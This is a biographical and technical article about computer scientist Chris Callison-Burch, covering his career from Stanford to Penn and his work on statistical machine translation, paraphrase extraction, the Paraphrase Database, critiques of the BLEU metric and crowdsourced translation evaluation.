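# Chris Callison-Burch: from machine translation research to professor of natural language processing at Penn

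## Education, academic posts and honours

Chris Callison-Burch is an American computer scientist and the Raj and Neera Singh Professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). He works in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how to get computers to handle human language. He is best known for his research on machine translation, paraphrases (different wordings with the same meaning) and crowdsourcing (in his work, paying many people online to produce and judge language data). In recent years he has worked mostly on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to his Penn homepage, he has published more than 250 papers, and other researchers have cited them over 40,000 times.

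### From hand-written rules to statistics

Callison-Burch came across the field in his last year of high school, at a visiting-day presentation on Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which combines computer science, linguistics, psychology and philosophy. Penn Engineering's profile of him, *Exactly the Most Exciting Time*, dates the visit to 1999, which must be wrong because he finished his Stanford degree in June 2000.

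Callison-Burch's honours thesis, *A Computer Model of a Grammar for English Questions* (2000), belongs to the end of a period when researchers taught computers language by writing rules for them. His adviser was the linguist Ivan Sag, who spent four decades on models of language precise enough to implement and test, as Bender wrote in the obituary *Ivan A. Sag*. Sag and a colleague, Jonathan Ginzburg, had a theory of how English questions work. Callison-Burch turned it into a grammar that a computer could run, using software that others at Stanford had built.

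Everything in such a grammar has to be explicit. The entry for the verb "wonder" specifies that it takes a question, so the program accepts "Kim wondered who left" and rejects "Kim wondered that Sandy left". Each question gets a logical form made up of a proposition and a set of unknowns. "Did someone leave?" has no unknowns, "Who left?" has one, and "Who greeted who?" has two. Callison-Burch pointed out that two grammars could translate between languages, one turning a sentence into its logical form and the other turning that form into a sentence of another language. He said the main difficulty was that a rule a linguist adds to cover more sentences can interact unexpectedly with existing rules and make the grammar accept sentences that are not English.

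After Stanford he joined an internet company that licensed translation software from several vendors. This was almost certainly Amikai, a San Francisco firm that resold such software as an online service, though Penn Engineering does not name it. Callison-Burch described his work there in *Upping the Ante for "Best of Breed" Machine Translation Providers* (2001), published just after he left for Edinburgh.

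Amikai usually chose one translation engine for each pair of languages. Callison-Burch's program ran several engines on every sentence and kept the output that looked most like fluent English. It measured fluency using counts of word sequences in about two million words of English from magazine articles, chat messages and search questions. From these counts it estimated how likely each word was to follow the two words before it, then multiplied the estimates to score the sentence. For one Japanese sentence, the program chose "It is spring vacation from tomorrow" over candidates including "Spring it is a day off from tomorrow".

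On 100 Japanese chat sentences, the program chose the top-rated translation 74% of the time, against 70% for the best single engine. On 154 sentences from French web pages, the figures were 84% and 76%. These results overstate the gains a little, because the person rating the output spoke only English and judged fluency, which was also the program's own criterion. To check separately whether fluency was a fair proxy for quality, Callison-Burch had nine bilingual people rate sentences for fluency and then rank them as translations. The two orderings agreed about 91% of the time under the stricter way of counting ties.

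He also proposed that the company build its own translation systems using statistical learning. The company declined, and he went to graduate school to work on the idea.

Statistical machine translation, the approach he had in mind, depends on a parallel corpus: a collection of texts in one language matched sentence by sentence with their translations in another. The records of the Canadian parliament, in English and French, are a well-known example. The program learns probabilities from the corpus, so nobody has to write translation rules. Callison-Burch and Koehn (2005), in *Introduction to Statistical Machine Translation*, a summer-school course, put the task in one line:

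$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_e \; p(e)\,p(f \mid e)$$

Here *f* is the foreign sentence and *e* is any candidate English sentence. The first probability, *p(e)*, measures how plausible the candidate is as English and is estimated from English text alone, much as in the Amikai program. The second, *p(f | e)*, measures how well the foreign sentence matches the candidate in meaning and is estimated from the parallel corpus. The program searches for the candidate with the highest product of the two. The probabilities are based mostly on counts. If "worked" occurs 100 times in the corpus and corresponds to the French "oeuvré" in 13 of them, the estimated probability of "oeuvré" given "worked" is 13%.

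Callison-Burch and Koehn told their students that they could build a system in around two weeks for any pair of languages with enough data, without hiring linguists. The drawback they listed was that the method did not deal explicitly with syntax, the subject of Callison-Burch's Stanford thesis.

### Edinburgh and Linear B

Callison-Burch received his master's degree from Edinburgh in October 2002 and his doctorate in February 2008, according to his *CV* (Callison-Burch, 2026). Miles Osborne supervised his master's thesis, on using several translation models to produce training data for one another. Osborne and Mark Steedman supervised his doctoral thesis, *Paraphrasing and Translation*. In it he showed how to find paraphrases in parallel corpora and use them to translate words missing from a system's training data. He also argued that scores from the standard automatic method of evaluating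 translations did not reliably match human judgments.

Callison-Burch's CV is a better guide to his dates than the online biographies that give 2003 for his doctoral thesis and 2008 for the start of his first job at Johns Hopkins University. He maintains the CV himself, last updated it on August 30, 2026, and gives a month for every degree and post. Other evidence also supports it, since a 2003 thesis would have come only about a year after his master's, and an older University of Pennsylvania profile, *Chris Callison-Burch*, records six years at Johns Hopkins, which means he started in 2007. He evidently started the job some months before Edinburgh awarded his doctorate.

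While he was a doctoral student, Callison-Burch also co-founded a company, Linear B. The 2005 course slides list him as its co-founder, and the University of Edinburgh's poster of new businesses, *Ideas to the Marketplace*, lists Linear B among both start-ups and SMART award winners. Penn Engineering mentions a start-up with a grant from the Scottish government, and his CV lists a £45,000 SMART:Scotland grant for 2002 to 2005, but neither names the company. Scottish Enterprise, the country's economic development agency, gives these grants to small and medium-sized firms for commercial projects that are "high risk, highly ambitious", a phrase quoted in Bdaily's *Five "highly ambitious" student startups receive £500k in grant funding* (2022).

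Linear B built statistical translation systems and looked for ways to let people improve the output. Callison-Burch, Bannard and Schroeder (2004), in *Improved Statistical Translation Through Editing*, described a system whose translations improved as users corrected them. The following year the company entered a translation evaluation run by NIST, the American standards institute. Callison-Burch described the entry in *Linear B System Description for the 2005 NIST MT Evaluation Exercise* (2005). The entry was unusual because it relied on English speakers who knew no Arabic to improve translations of 100 Arabic news articles. For some articles they just edited the machine's English. For others they chose from a chart of probable English translations for each Arabic phrase, then edited the result.

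One person gave up on editing a machine-translated headline that began "The Group Include Blue Whiting" and asked for the chart. With the chart, the editor turned the headline into an intelligible report of a militant group claiming an assassination in Iraq. Participants found the chart slow but felt more confident in what they produced. It is hard to know whether that confidence was justified, because Callison-Burch gave examples and a list of questions for later analysis but no scores. Someone who cannot read the original also has no way to notice a wrong choice that reads well.

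Google then launched its own free translation service. Penn Engineering reports that this undercut the start-up's business case and led Callison-Burch to settle on an academic career.

### Johns Hopkins and Penn

He returned to the United States in 2007 to join the research faculty at Johns Hopkins, in its Center for Language and Speech Processing. His posts since then, with the dates from Callison-Burch's CV, are these:

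| Dates | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| June 2007 – June 2010 | Assistant research professor | Johns Hopkins |
| June 2010 – August 2013 | Associate research professor | Johns Hopkins |
| September 2013 – June 2017 | Aravind K. Joshi Term Assistant Professor | Penn |
| June 2017 – July 2024 | Associate professor | Penn |
| December 2018 – December 2020 | Visiting researcher, part-time | Google, New York |
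| January 2023 – August 2023 | Visiting research scientist | Allen Institute for AI, Seattle |
| September 2023 – August 2024 | Visiting research scientist, part-time | Allen Institute for AI, Seattle |
| July 2024 – July 2026 | Professor | Penn |
| July 2026 – present | Raj and Neera Singh Professor of Artificial Intelligence | Penn |

During his years at Johns Hopkins, he did much of the work that made his name, including the translation software Moses, the first release of the Paraphrase Database, and early studies with paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, was an important backer, giving him just under $1.1 million in three stages between 2008 and 2015 through its Computer Science Study Panel alone. When he looked for a tenure-track post, the kind that can lead to a permanent professorship, he had offers from Carnegie Mellon,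 Johns Hopkins and Penn.

Fifteen doctoral students have graduated under his supervision, ten from Penn and five from Johns Hopkins. Three took faculty posts: Ellie Pavlick at Brown, Daphne Ippolito at Carnegie Mellon and Harry Li Zhang at Drexel. Most of the others went into industry. Omar Zaidan, the first to finish, is at Amazon, Anne Cocos is at Netflix and Courtney Napoles is at Grammarly, while Juri Ganitkevitch and Xuchen Yao co-founded companies. Four of his seven postdoctoral researchers became professors, including Wei Xu at Georgia Tech and Derry Wijaya at Boston University. Many of these students and postdocs co-wrote the work he is known for, and Ganitkevitch and Pavlick led papers on the Paraphrase Database.

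In 2014 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave him a $50,000 research fellowship, an award for scientists early in their careers. He has also held several positions in the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main learned society for NLP. He co-chaired the programme of EMNLP, one of the field's largest conferences, in 2015, and was general chair of the ACL's annual conference in 2017. He has chaired the executive board of the ACL's North American chapter and served on the editorial boards of the ACL's two journals, and he was the association's sponsorship director from 2020 to 2025.

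### Teaching

Callison-Burch publishes his ratings from Penn students, who score instructors from 0 (poor) to 4 (excellent). In his first two years, he taught courses on crowdsourcing and machine translation with 25 to 51 students and scored between 3.2 and 3.6. He then taught Data Structures and Algorithms, which had 174 students in 2015 and more than 200 in each of the next two years. He scored 2.2 in both 2015 and 2016, and 1.7, between "fair" and "good", in Fall 2017.

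He did not teach that course again, so part of the later recovery in his ratings came from a change of subject. That can't explain all of it, because his ratings also rose within a single course. He first taught Penn's Artificial Intelligence class in Fall 2018, to 101 students, and scored 2.5. He scored 3.3 a year later with 148 students, and 3.5 in Fall 2022 with 363 students on campus. In Fall 2025 he scored 3.2 on campus, with 386 students, and 3.5 online, with 286. In Spring 2026 he scored 3.6 in his Natural Language Processing class, which had 251 students.

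By 2024 the on-campus AI course was full. In Government Technology's *UPenn's AI Masters Program Intends to Shape Policy, New Jobs*, a reprint of a *Philadelphia Inquirer* story, Callison-Burch said that the largest lecture hall available seats 400 and that he could not take more students "unless we move to the sports stadium". The story described an online master's degree in artificial intelligence that would get around this limit. Callison-Burch was its faculty director, and the first classes were due in spring 2025.

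Students on the degree can take the courses at their own pace, which lets them keep their jobs. The subjects listed in Penn Engineering's *FOCUS ON FACULTY* (2026) include classical AI, machine learning, NLP, generative AI, graphics processor programming and ethics. There are no compulsory live sessions, but Callison-Burch holds a weekly office hour for his own class, where topics include the lectures, AI in the news and career advice.

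In April 2026 he received a Lindback Award for Distinguished Teaching. McMahon (2026) describes the awards, which date from 1961, as the university's highest teaching honour for faculty in *Two Penn Engineers Receive 2026 Lindback Awards*. He had already won one Penn Engineering award for teaching and advising and two more for advising alone. On the University of Pennsylvania's *Awards* page, his department commended him mainly for work outside the lecture hall: his research with undergraduates, his part in shaping its degree programmes, the online master's, and his efforts to help the public understand AI.

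## Teaching computers to translate and to paraphrase

### Phrase-based translation, step by step

In Edinburgh, Callison-Burch worked on phrase-based statistical translation systems. Earlier statistical systems, in the 1990s, translated word by word. A phrase-based system treats short runs of words as single units, so it can learn a common adjective-noun pair along with its word order in French. Any run of words counts as a phrase, even if it isn't a grammatical unit, such as "create equal".

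Building a system starts with word alignment, or working out which words correspond in each sentence pair of a parallel corpus. A program does this without human help, first treating every possible link between words in the two sentences as equally likely. Links between words that often appear in matching sentences then become more probable. The program uses the new probabilities to re-estimate the links, and repeats this until the estimates settle.

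The system then extracts phrase pairs from the aligned sentences. It accepts an English phrase and a French phrase as a pair if at least one link joins them and no link runs from a word inside the pair to a word outside it. Unlinked words can be included at the edges, which later caused trouble for paraphrasing. The system counts the pairs across the corpus to give each one a probability, and the resulting list is the phrase table.

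To translate a new sentence, a program called a decoder splits it into phrases, looks up their translations and tries out different choices and orders. There are too many combinations to check them all, so the decoder builds translations from left to right and drops partial ones that score badly. It is looking for the English sentence *e* with the highest total score for the foreign sentence *f*:

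$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_e \sum_m \lambda_m h_m(e,f)$$

Each *h* is one measure of quality and each λ is the weight it gets. If the only measures are the logarithms of *p(e)* and *p(f | e)*, weighted equally, this is the same as the formula Callison-Burch taught in 2005. In *Improved Statistical Machine Translation Using Paraphrases* (2006), Callison-Burch, Koehn and Osborne used eight measures. One measured the fluency of the English, four came from phrase and word probabilities in both directions, and the others controlled the number of words, the number of phrases and the amount of reordering. They chose the weights that gave the best BLEU score on a set of practice sentences. BLEU is an automatic measure of similarity to human translations.

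*Moses* (Koehn, Hoang and colleagues, 2007) illustrates translation with a small example, turning "i am buying you a green cat" into French. The phrase table lists *achète* for "am buying", *vous* for "you", and both *un* and *une* for "a". The decoder has to choose *un*, move *vous* in front of the verb and put *vert* after *chat* to produce "je vous achète un chat vert".

### Moses and Joshua

Before Moses, most researchers in the field used private software, so each new group had to rebuild the same components and had trouble comparing results. Moses was a free toolkit that covered the whole process, from preparing the data to scoring the output. It had passed 1,000 downloads by March 2007. Hoang and Koehn called it popular with many researchers in *Design of the Moses Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2008). According to Penn Engineering, the European Union used Moses to produce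 draft translations.

The toolkit also had new features that let users attach grammatical information to each word, such as its dictionary form, and give the decoder several competing transcriptions from a speech recogniser instead of just one. Another feature loaded only the part of the phrase table needed for each sentence. On one Chinese-English task, this cut the table's memory use from 1.7 gigabytes to under 20 megabytes, with no loss of quality or speed.

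IBM researchers pioneered statistical machine translation around 1990, and phrase-based models arrived in the early 2000s, as Philipp Koehn and Hieu Hoang (2012) told their students in *Machine Translation with Open Source Software*. Penn Engineering's profile of Callison-Burch therefore gives him too much credit when it says that his most-cited paper, evidently the one on Moses, "introduced the statistical approach". The Moses paper cites a 2003 paper by Koehn and two others for the phrase-based approach. Hoang and Koehn started Moses in 2005 as a successor to an earlier decoder, Pharaoh.

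The paper has 14 authors from eight institutions. Koehn is listed first, Hoang second and Callison-Burch fourth. Callison-Burch's affiliation is given as Edinburgh because the paper appeared in the same month he started at Johns Hopkins. It doesn't specify who did what, so his share is hard to judge. He helped build and publish the toolkit that opened the field to more people, but he didn't invent the method.

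In 2009, Callison-Burch and colleagues at Johns Hopkins released Joshua, another open-source toolkit, but one that used rules with slots. A rule might match French *ne X pas* with English "not X", where X stands for any phrase the system can translate. One such rule can reorder long stretches of a sentence, which is hard to do with a table of fixed phrases. Version 6 added a phrase-based decoder and came with "language packs", ready-made models for people who wanted translations without training a system themselves.

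### Finding paraphrases through another language

A phrase table links English phrases to foreign ones, and so indirectly links English phrases to each other. In *Paraphrasing with Bilingual Parallel Corpora*, Bannard and Callison-Burch (2005) used these indirect links to find paraphrases. Earlier researchers had mostly compared different English translations of the same book. One translation of a French novel has "Emma burst into tears" where another has "Emma cried", so the two expressions probably mean the same thing. But few texts have several English translations, while bilingual parallel corpora are plentiful.

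Colin Bannard and Callison-Burch's approach, the pivot method, goes from English into another language and back. In the proceedings of the European Parliament, "under control" corresponds to the German *unter Kontrolle*. Elsewhere in the proceedings *unter Kontrolle* corresponds to "in check", which makes "in check" a candidate paraphrase of "under control". The probability of a paraphrase *e₂* for a phrase *e₁* is a sum over all the foreign phrases *f* that connect them:

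$$p(e_2 \mid e_1) = \sum_f p(f \mid e_1)\,p(e_2 \mid f)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "under control" becomes *unter Kontrolle* 80% of the time and *im Griff* the other 20%. Suppose also that "in check" is the English for *unter Kontrolle* 10% of the time and for *im Griff* 15% of the time. Then:

$$p(\text{in check} \mid \text{under control}) = 0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.11$$

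If *unter Kontrolle* is translated as "curbed" 5% of the time and *im Griff* never is, "curbed" scores 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and ranks below "in check". Much of the remaining probability goes to "under control" itself, which the method excludes.

A simplification in the formula causes many of the method's mistakes. Strictly, the second probability should depend on the original English phrase as well as the foreign one. The formula leaves out the original phrase, so the method can't determine which sense of an ambiguous foreign phrase is the right one. French *baies*, for example, can mean berries, bays or equipment racks, which is probably why a database later built with the method listed "embayments" and "racks" among its top three paraphrases of "berries".

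Ambiguous English phrases cause a similar problem. The candidates for "at work" included both "at the workplace" and "operate", which came from different German phrases. The method can also pair unrelated phrases if the alignment program links the wrong words.

To measure how much alignment errors hurt the paraphrases, Bannard and Callison-Burch randomly selected 46 English phrases from those in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary database, that occurred repeatedly in part of their German-English corpus. They corrected the alignments for these phrases by hand and compared the results with those from automatic alignments. They then substituted the paraphrases into real sentences, which produced 1,366 different sentences. Two native speakers judged whether each sentence kept its meaning and was still grammatical. The table gives the results for the top-ranked paraphrases. The "with fluency" column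 is for paraphrases chosen partly by a language model's score for how natural the whole sentence was.

| Source of the paraphrases | Meaning and grammar correct | With fluency | Meaning correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, hand-corrected alignments | 74.9% | 71.7% | 84.7% |
| German, automatic alignments | 48.9% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Four languages, automatic alignments | 55.0% | 57.4% | 65.4% |
| Automatic alignments, same sense only | 57.0% | 61.9% | 70.4% |

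Bad alignments did the most harm, reducing accuracy by 26 percentage points. Adding French, Spanish and Italian recovered about six of these, partly because an alignment error in one language is unlikely to recur in the others. Restricting paraphrases to the right sense recovered eight. However, Bannard and Callison-Burch identified the sense from the German translation of each test sentence, which someone who just wants to paraphrase English wouldn't have.

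### Translating words a system has never seen

Callison-Burch next used paraphrases to improve translation. Statistical systems of the time could not translate a word that was missing from their training corpus, so they dropped it or copied it into the output unchanged. A Spanish-English system trained on a corpus of 100,000 words learned translations for only about 30% of the different words in a test set. The system needed nearly ten million words of training text to get above 90%.

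Callison-Burch and colleagues made a translation system use paraphrases in the source language when it had no translation for a phrase. If the system had no translation for the Spanish *encargarnos* but had "ensure" as a translation of its paraphrase *garantizar*, it could translate *encargarnos* as "ensure" too. They found the Spanish paraphrases by pivoting through eight other European languages, then copied the paraphrases' known translations into new entries in the phrase table. They added the paraphrase probability to the scoring formula as a ninth measure, so the decoder could give doubtful entries less weight.

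They tested this on Spanish and French, with training corpora of 10,000 to 320,000 sentence pairs. With the smallest Spanish corpus, the share of distinct test words that had a translation rose from 48% to 90%. For four-word sequences, it rose from 3% to 16%. A judge compared samples of the new translations with human ones and found that 48% had the right meaning when the system paraphrased only single words, and 64% when it also paraphrased longer phrases. Without paraphrasing, the system translated none of the unknown words correctly.

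BLEU scores rose more modestly. With 10,000 sentence pairs, they went from 22.6 to 23.3 for Spanish and from 21.9 to 23.7 for French, though BLEU gave no credit for 60% to 75% of the translations that the judge accepted. With 320,000 pairs, the French score rose by 0.3 points and the Spanish score did not rise. When the researchers left out the ninth measure, adding paraphrases of longer phrases lowered the smallest Spanish system's score from 22.6 to 20.6.

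The method therefore helps most when translated text is scarce, but the experiment only simulated scarcity. The researchers used only a little of the available Spanish-English text, but they still had large corpora pairing Spanish with eight other languages. Many languages with few English translations also have few translations into other languages.

Callison-Burch combined the two lines of work in his doctoral thesis, *Paraphrasing and Translation*, and in a March 2006 talk of the same title.

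### Keeping paraphrases grammatical

At Johns Hopkins he returned to a flaw in the pivot method caused by unlinked words at the edges of phrases. In one sentence pair, the Spanish *la igualdad* lined up with "equal", but the neighbouring English words "to create" had no link. The extraction rule therefore paired *la igualdad* with "equal", "create equal" and "to create equal". The pivot method then treated all three as paraphrases, even though replacing "create equal" with "equal" removes the sentence's verb.

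In *Syntactic Constraints on Paraphrases Extracted from Parallel Corpora* (2008), Callison-Burch ran the method on 900,000 phrases and got paraphrases for 400,000 of them. For 73% of the phrases, the top-ranked paraphrase was just a longer or shorter version of the original.

He solved this by analysing the grammar of the English sentences and accepting a paraphrase only if it had the same grammatical type as the original. "Equal" as an adjective could then become "same" or "fair", but not "equality" or "equally". This cut the 73% to 24%. But it also cut the number of phrases with any paraphrase to 90,000, because a run of words like "create equal" has no ordinary grammatical type.

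He recovered many of these by using labels that describe what a phrase lacks. For example, "create equal" is labeled as a verb phrase missing a noun phrase on its right, and that noun phrase is itself missing a plural noun. The notation came from a theory of grammar associated with his former adviser Mark Steedman. The labels let him paraphrase 250,000 phrases.

Annotators rated paraphrases of 380 phrases in 1,195 sentences. The original pivot method produced a paraphrase with both the right meaning and correct grammar 30% of the time, or 36% with a language model to check fluency. The best version of the new method reached 55%. Nearly all of the improvement was in grammar. The share of grammatical sentences rose from 35% with the original method without the language model to 68%, while the share with the right meaning rose only from 56% to 61%. The strictest versions produced no paraphrase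 for about a quarter of the sentences.

The original method did worse here than in 2005, probably because the test was harder. Callison-Burch had picked the phrases at random instead of from a dictionary, and the sentences came from news commentary instead of the parliamentary debates the system had learned from. He published the code and data in November 2008 with *HOW-TO GUIDE for Extracting Syntactically Constrained Paraphrases*, written for people who wanted paraphrases for their own software and for researchers who wanted to check his results.

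### The Paraphrase Database

By 2013, several groups had extracted paraphrases with the pivot method, each for its own use. That year Callison-Burch, his student Ganitkevitch and Benjamin Van Durme, a colleague at Johns Hopkins, released a collection that anyone could download, *PPDB* (Ganitkevitch et al., 2013). To build it, they pooled 106 million sentence pairs, with more than two billion English words, and pivoted through 22 languages.

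The English part of the Paraphrase Database (PPDB) had 221.4 million entries, but 52 million of these paired an expression with itself. Of the 169.6 million real paraphrases, 7.6 million were for single words, 68.4 million were for longer phrases, and 93.6 million were patterns with slots, like Joshua's translation rules. One pattern turns "the X of the Ys" into "the Ys' X". A Spanish part had 161.6 million real paraphrases.

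Ganitkevitch and his co-authors added a second kind of evidence, the words that appear around each phrase in English text. They recorded, for example, that "the long-term" came before "plans" 97 times and after "revise" 43 times. Two phrases that appear near similar words get a high similarity score. These scores are unreliable by themselves. An earlier collection that relied on context had matched "thrown into prison" with "ordered the execution of". Pivoting rarely produces that kind of mistake, since translators seldom use one foreign phrase for both, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

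With so many entries, the ranking matters a great deal. In 2015, Ellie Pavlick led the work on a second version, described in *PPDB 2.0*. She, Rastogi and colleagues had people rate every paraphrase listed for 100 phrases from Wikipedia. Only 16% of the paraphrases averaged at least 3 on a five-point scale, and 4% averaged 4 or more.

The first version ranked paraphrases with a formula whose weights the researchers chose by hand. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.41, no better than the plain pivot probability from 2005. For the new version, five people rated each of 26,455 pairs, and the team fitted a statistical model to their ratings using 209 features of each pair. On phrases not used in the fitting, the model's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.71. "Embayments" and "racks" dropped out of the top ten paraphrases for "berries", and "strawberries" and "raspberries" became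 the top two.

A strawberry is a kind of berry, though, so "strawberries" is not really a paraphrase of "berries". In *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing*, Pavlick, Bos and colleagues dealt with this by labelling the relation between the two phrases in each pair. The relation could be equivalence ("distant" and "remote"), entailment, where one phrase implies the other ("little girl" and "girl"), exclusion ("close" and "open"), some other connection ("swim" and "water") or none ("car" and "family"). Equivalence was the most common relation in the smallest edition of the database, which had about 700,000 pairs, but in the largest, with more than 77 million, unrelated pairs were the most common.

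The team trained a program to assign the labels, using examples marked by paid online workers. Its labels matched the workers' on 79% of new pairs. The team then gave the program's labels to a system that tries to prove whether one sentence follows from another. With WordNet alone, the system found 1,051 proofs. Adding the PPDB labels raised this by 17%, to 1,230, but the share of correct answers rose only from 77.5% to 78.4%. With the workers' labels instead, the share was 78.6%, so better automatic labelling would have made little difference on this test.

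Other researchers used PPDB to measure how similar two texts are and to improve the lists of numbers that programs use to represent word meanings. Callison-Burch's own group also applied it to text simplification. Programs for this task usually learned from texts simplified by hand, which are scarce because they are expensive to produce. Xu, Napoles and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing Statistical Machine Translation for Text Simplification*, treated simplification as translation from English into easier English and used a large collection of paraphrases to make up for the shortage. The same year, Pavlick and Callison-Burch, in *Simple PPDB*, released 4.5 million paraphrase rules, each scored for how much it simplifies.

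### What neural networks replaced

Neural networks have since replaced the earlier methods for both tasks. A neural translation system turns the whole source sentence into numbers and produces the translation piece by piece, without a phrase table. Each piece depends on the entire source and on the translation so far. Callison-Burch told Penn Engineering that this era began when chips made for video games turned out to be ideal for training large networks, which could then use the text and algorithms already available.

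Moses has remained in use in a smaller role. In the release notes for Moses 4.0, its developers announced that this would be the last fully tested version for the foreseeable future, because they expected less support from researchers. They added that people still used Moses as the standard statistical system for comparison and to prepare text for neural systems, and that organisations which had invested in it still ran it in production.

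Researchers can now ask a large language model to write the paraphrases they need. In *StyleDistance* (2025), Ajay Patel, Callison-Burch and others at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere used one to write sentences with nearly the same meaning in different styles, covering 40 style features. They needed these sentences to train a program to recognise writing style regardless of topic. PPDB 2.0 also had style labels, for paraphrases of "the end" ranging from "the finalization" to "the last part", but it could only label phrases that had already appeared in someone's translation.

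## Judging translations and gathering data from crowds

### What BLEU counts

In Callison-Burch's paraphrase experiment, BLEU gave no credit for most of the new translations that a human judge accepted. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn explained how this happens and argued that the field relied too heavily on the score.

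BLEU compares a system's output with one or more human translations, called references. For each length *n* from one to four words, it measures the share of the output's word sequences that also appear in a reference. This share is the precision, *pₙ*, and the score combines all four:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

The weights *wₙ* are normally 1/4 each, which makes the second factor the geometric mean of the four precisions. *BP* is a penalty for short output. Without it, a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to be correct. *BP* equals 1 if *c* is greater than *r*, and otherwise *e* to the power 1 − *r/c*, where *c* is the length of the output and *r* is the reference length closest to *c*. The maximum score is 1, though researchers often multiply scores by 100.

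One system in the 2005 NIST evaluation produced a sentence about a man who "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane", and ended it with "which will to Miami, Florida". Counting punctuation marks, the output has 18 words, of which 15 appear in the four references. So do 10 of its 17 pairs, 5 of its 16 triples and 3 of its 15 four-word sequences. One reference is also 18 words long, so there is no penalty:

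$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\tfrac{15}{18} \times \tfrac{10}{17} \times \tfrac{5}{16} \times \tfrac{3}{15}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.42$$

Seven pairs of neighbouring words in this sentence have no match in the references. Cutting the sentence between the words of each pair gives eight pieces, which can be put in any order without losing a match. All 40,320 orders therefore score 0.42, including "Which will to the American plane he was appeared calm, taken when to Miami, Florida". Some longer sentences in the evaluation had more than 10⁷³ such orders. Callison-Burch and colleagues also pointed out that "when" and "taken", which match nothing in the references, could be replaced with "black" and "helicopters" without changing the score.

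BLEU also gives every word the same weight, so omitting a name lowers the score no more than omitting "the". A synonym counts as a match only if one of the references contains it.

### When people and BLEU disagreed

Real systems don't shuffle their output, so the three researchers also looked for cases where BLEU and human judges disagreed in practice. In the NIST evaluation, two judges rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the reference's meaning it kept. One Arabic-English entry ranked first in the judges' ratings but sixth by BLEU.

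That entry came from Linear B, Callison-Burch's own company. He and his colleagues cited his description of the entry and explained that English speakers had edited the output, but they did not mention that he had co-founded the company.

One sentence shows how the two rankings differed. Linear B's version said that Iran's foreign minister "will not attend" a conference because Jordan's king had accused Iran of "interfering" in Iraq. The reference translation used "would boycott" and "meddling", so the synonyms did not count as matches in BLEU. The system that BLEU ranked second matched about as many word sequences, but its sentence was garbled and did not make clear that the minister was staying away. Judges gave the garbled version adequacy scores of 3 and 2, and gave Linear B's version 5 and 4.

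Across all seven entries, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in adequacy scores (R² = 0.14). Without Linear B, it accounted for 87%. This is good evidence that BLEU can badly underrate text that people have edited, but much weaker evidence about fully automatic systems, the kind researchers mostly used BLEU to compare.

The second case involved only automatic systems. The researchers compared Systran, a commercial program that used hand-written rules, with two statistical systems on French parliamentary text. They had trained one of the statistical systems on just 1/64 of the available data and chose it because its BLEU score was slightly above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system and placed Systran far higher than its BLEU score suggested. The statistical systems had learned from the same parliamentary proceedings that supplied the test sentences, which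 probably helped them match the references' wording.

BLEU costs almost nothing to run, so researchers can use it after every small change to a system. It also often agrees with human judges when the systems are alike, as the 87% figure suggests. Callison-Burch and his co-authors accepted both advantages and recommended keeping BLEU for tracking one system over time, comparing systems of the same type and setting a system's weights. They advised against using it to compare very different systems, or to detect improvements that BLEU captures poorly or that occur rarely in a test set. Some ideas that had failed to raise BLEU scores, such as adding syntax, might be worth testing again with human judges.

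Researchers now also use metrics such as COMET, which score translations with a neural network trained on human ratings. These metrics can score a synonym well even if no reference translation contains it.

### The workshop evaluations

An annual workshop on statistical machine translation, where research groups translated the same test sentences, produced human judgments on a large scale. In 2006, the year before Callison-Burch joined the organisers, Koehn and Monz (2006) reported on 14 teams in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, which used both BLEU and human ratings of fluency and adequacy. About 10 to 15 groups took part each year, and the organisers supplied Moses as a starting point to make it easier to take part, according to Koehn (2007) in *Evaluating Evaluation*, a talk in which he acknowledged "a lot of help from Chris Callison-Burch".

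Callison-Burch's University of Pennsylvania CV lists him as a co-author of the workshop's evaluation reports every year from 2007 to 2013, always with Koehn and Christof Monz. By 2008, judges were ranking five systems' translations of a sentence at a time, with ties allowed. Each system's score was the share of pairwise comparisons in which judges ranked its translation at least as high as the other system's.

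The judges were computational linguists who built translation systems, yet they often disagreed. When two of them compared the same pair of German-English translations in 2008, they gave the same verdict (better, worse or equal) 58% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues noted in *Crowd-Sourcing of Human Judgments of Machine Translation Fluency* that consistency declined over the following years. Inconsistent judgments also affect automatic metrics, because researchers validate them against human judgments.

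### Ten dollars' worth of judges

Most researchers thought human evaluation was too slow and expensive for everyday use. In *Fast, Cheap, and Creative*, Callison-Burch (2009) tested this belief on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Anyone can post tasks there, and workers choose which ones to do, sometimes for as little as a cent.

He reproduced the 2008 workshop's German-English ranking task, with 11 systems and 200 screens of translations. Five workers completed each screen, and he paid them $9.75 in total, or about a cent for each screen a worker completed. Workers who knew no German could rely on a professional translation shown beside the systems' translations.

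A single worker agreed with the experts 41% of the time. Combining five workers' rankings raised this to 53%, and giving more weight to reliable workers raised it to 58%, the rate at which the experts agreed with each other. Callison-Burch identified reliable workers either by comparing their first ten judgments with the experts' or by measuring how often they agreed with other workers. The two methods worked about equally well, which was useful because the second requires no experts.

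The weighting was necessary because the person who did the most work was among the worst, agreeing with experts barely more often than chance. Callison-Burch took this as a sign of random clicking. The weights made little difference when ranking whole systems, though. Either way, the crowd's ranking matched the experts' about as well as one group of experts matched another (a correlation of 0.78), while BLEU's correlation was about 0.3. BLEU would probably have done better if more than one reference translation had been available.

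He also had workers test how understandable the translations were. Some wrote questions about news articles, others answered them after reading only a translation, and a third group graded the answers. Readers of the best system's output got 85% right, compared with 94% for readers of a human translation and 50% for readers of the worst system's output. Someone deciding whether to use a system can understand these percentages, unlike a BLEU score.

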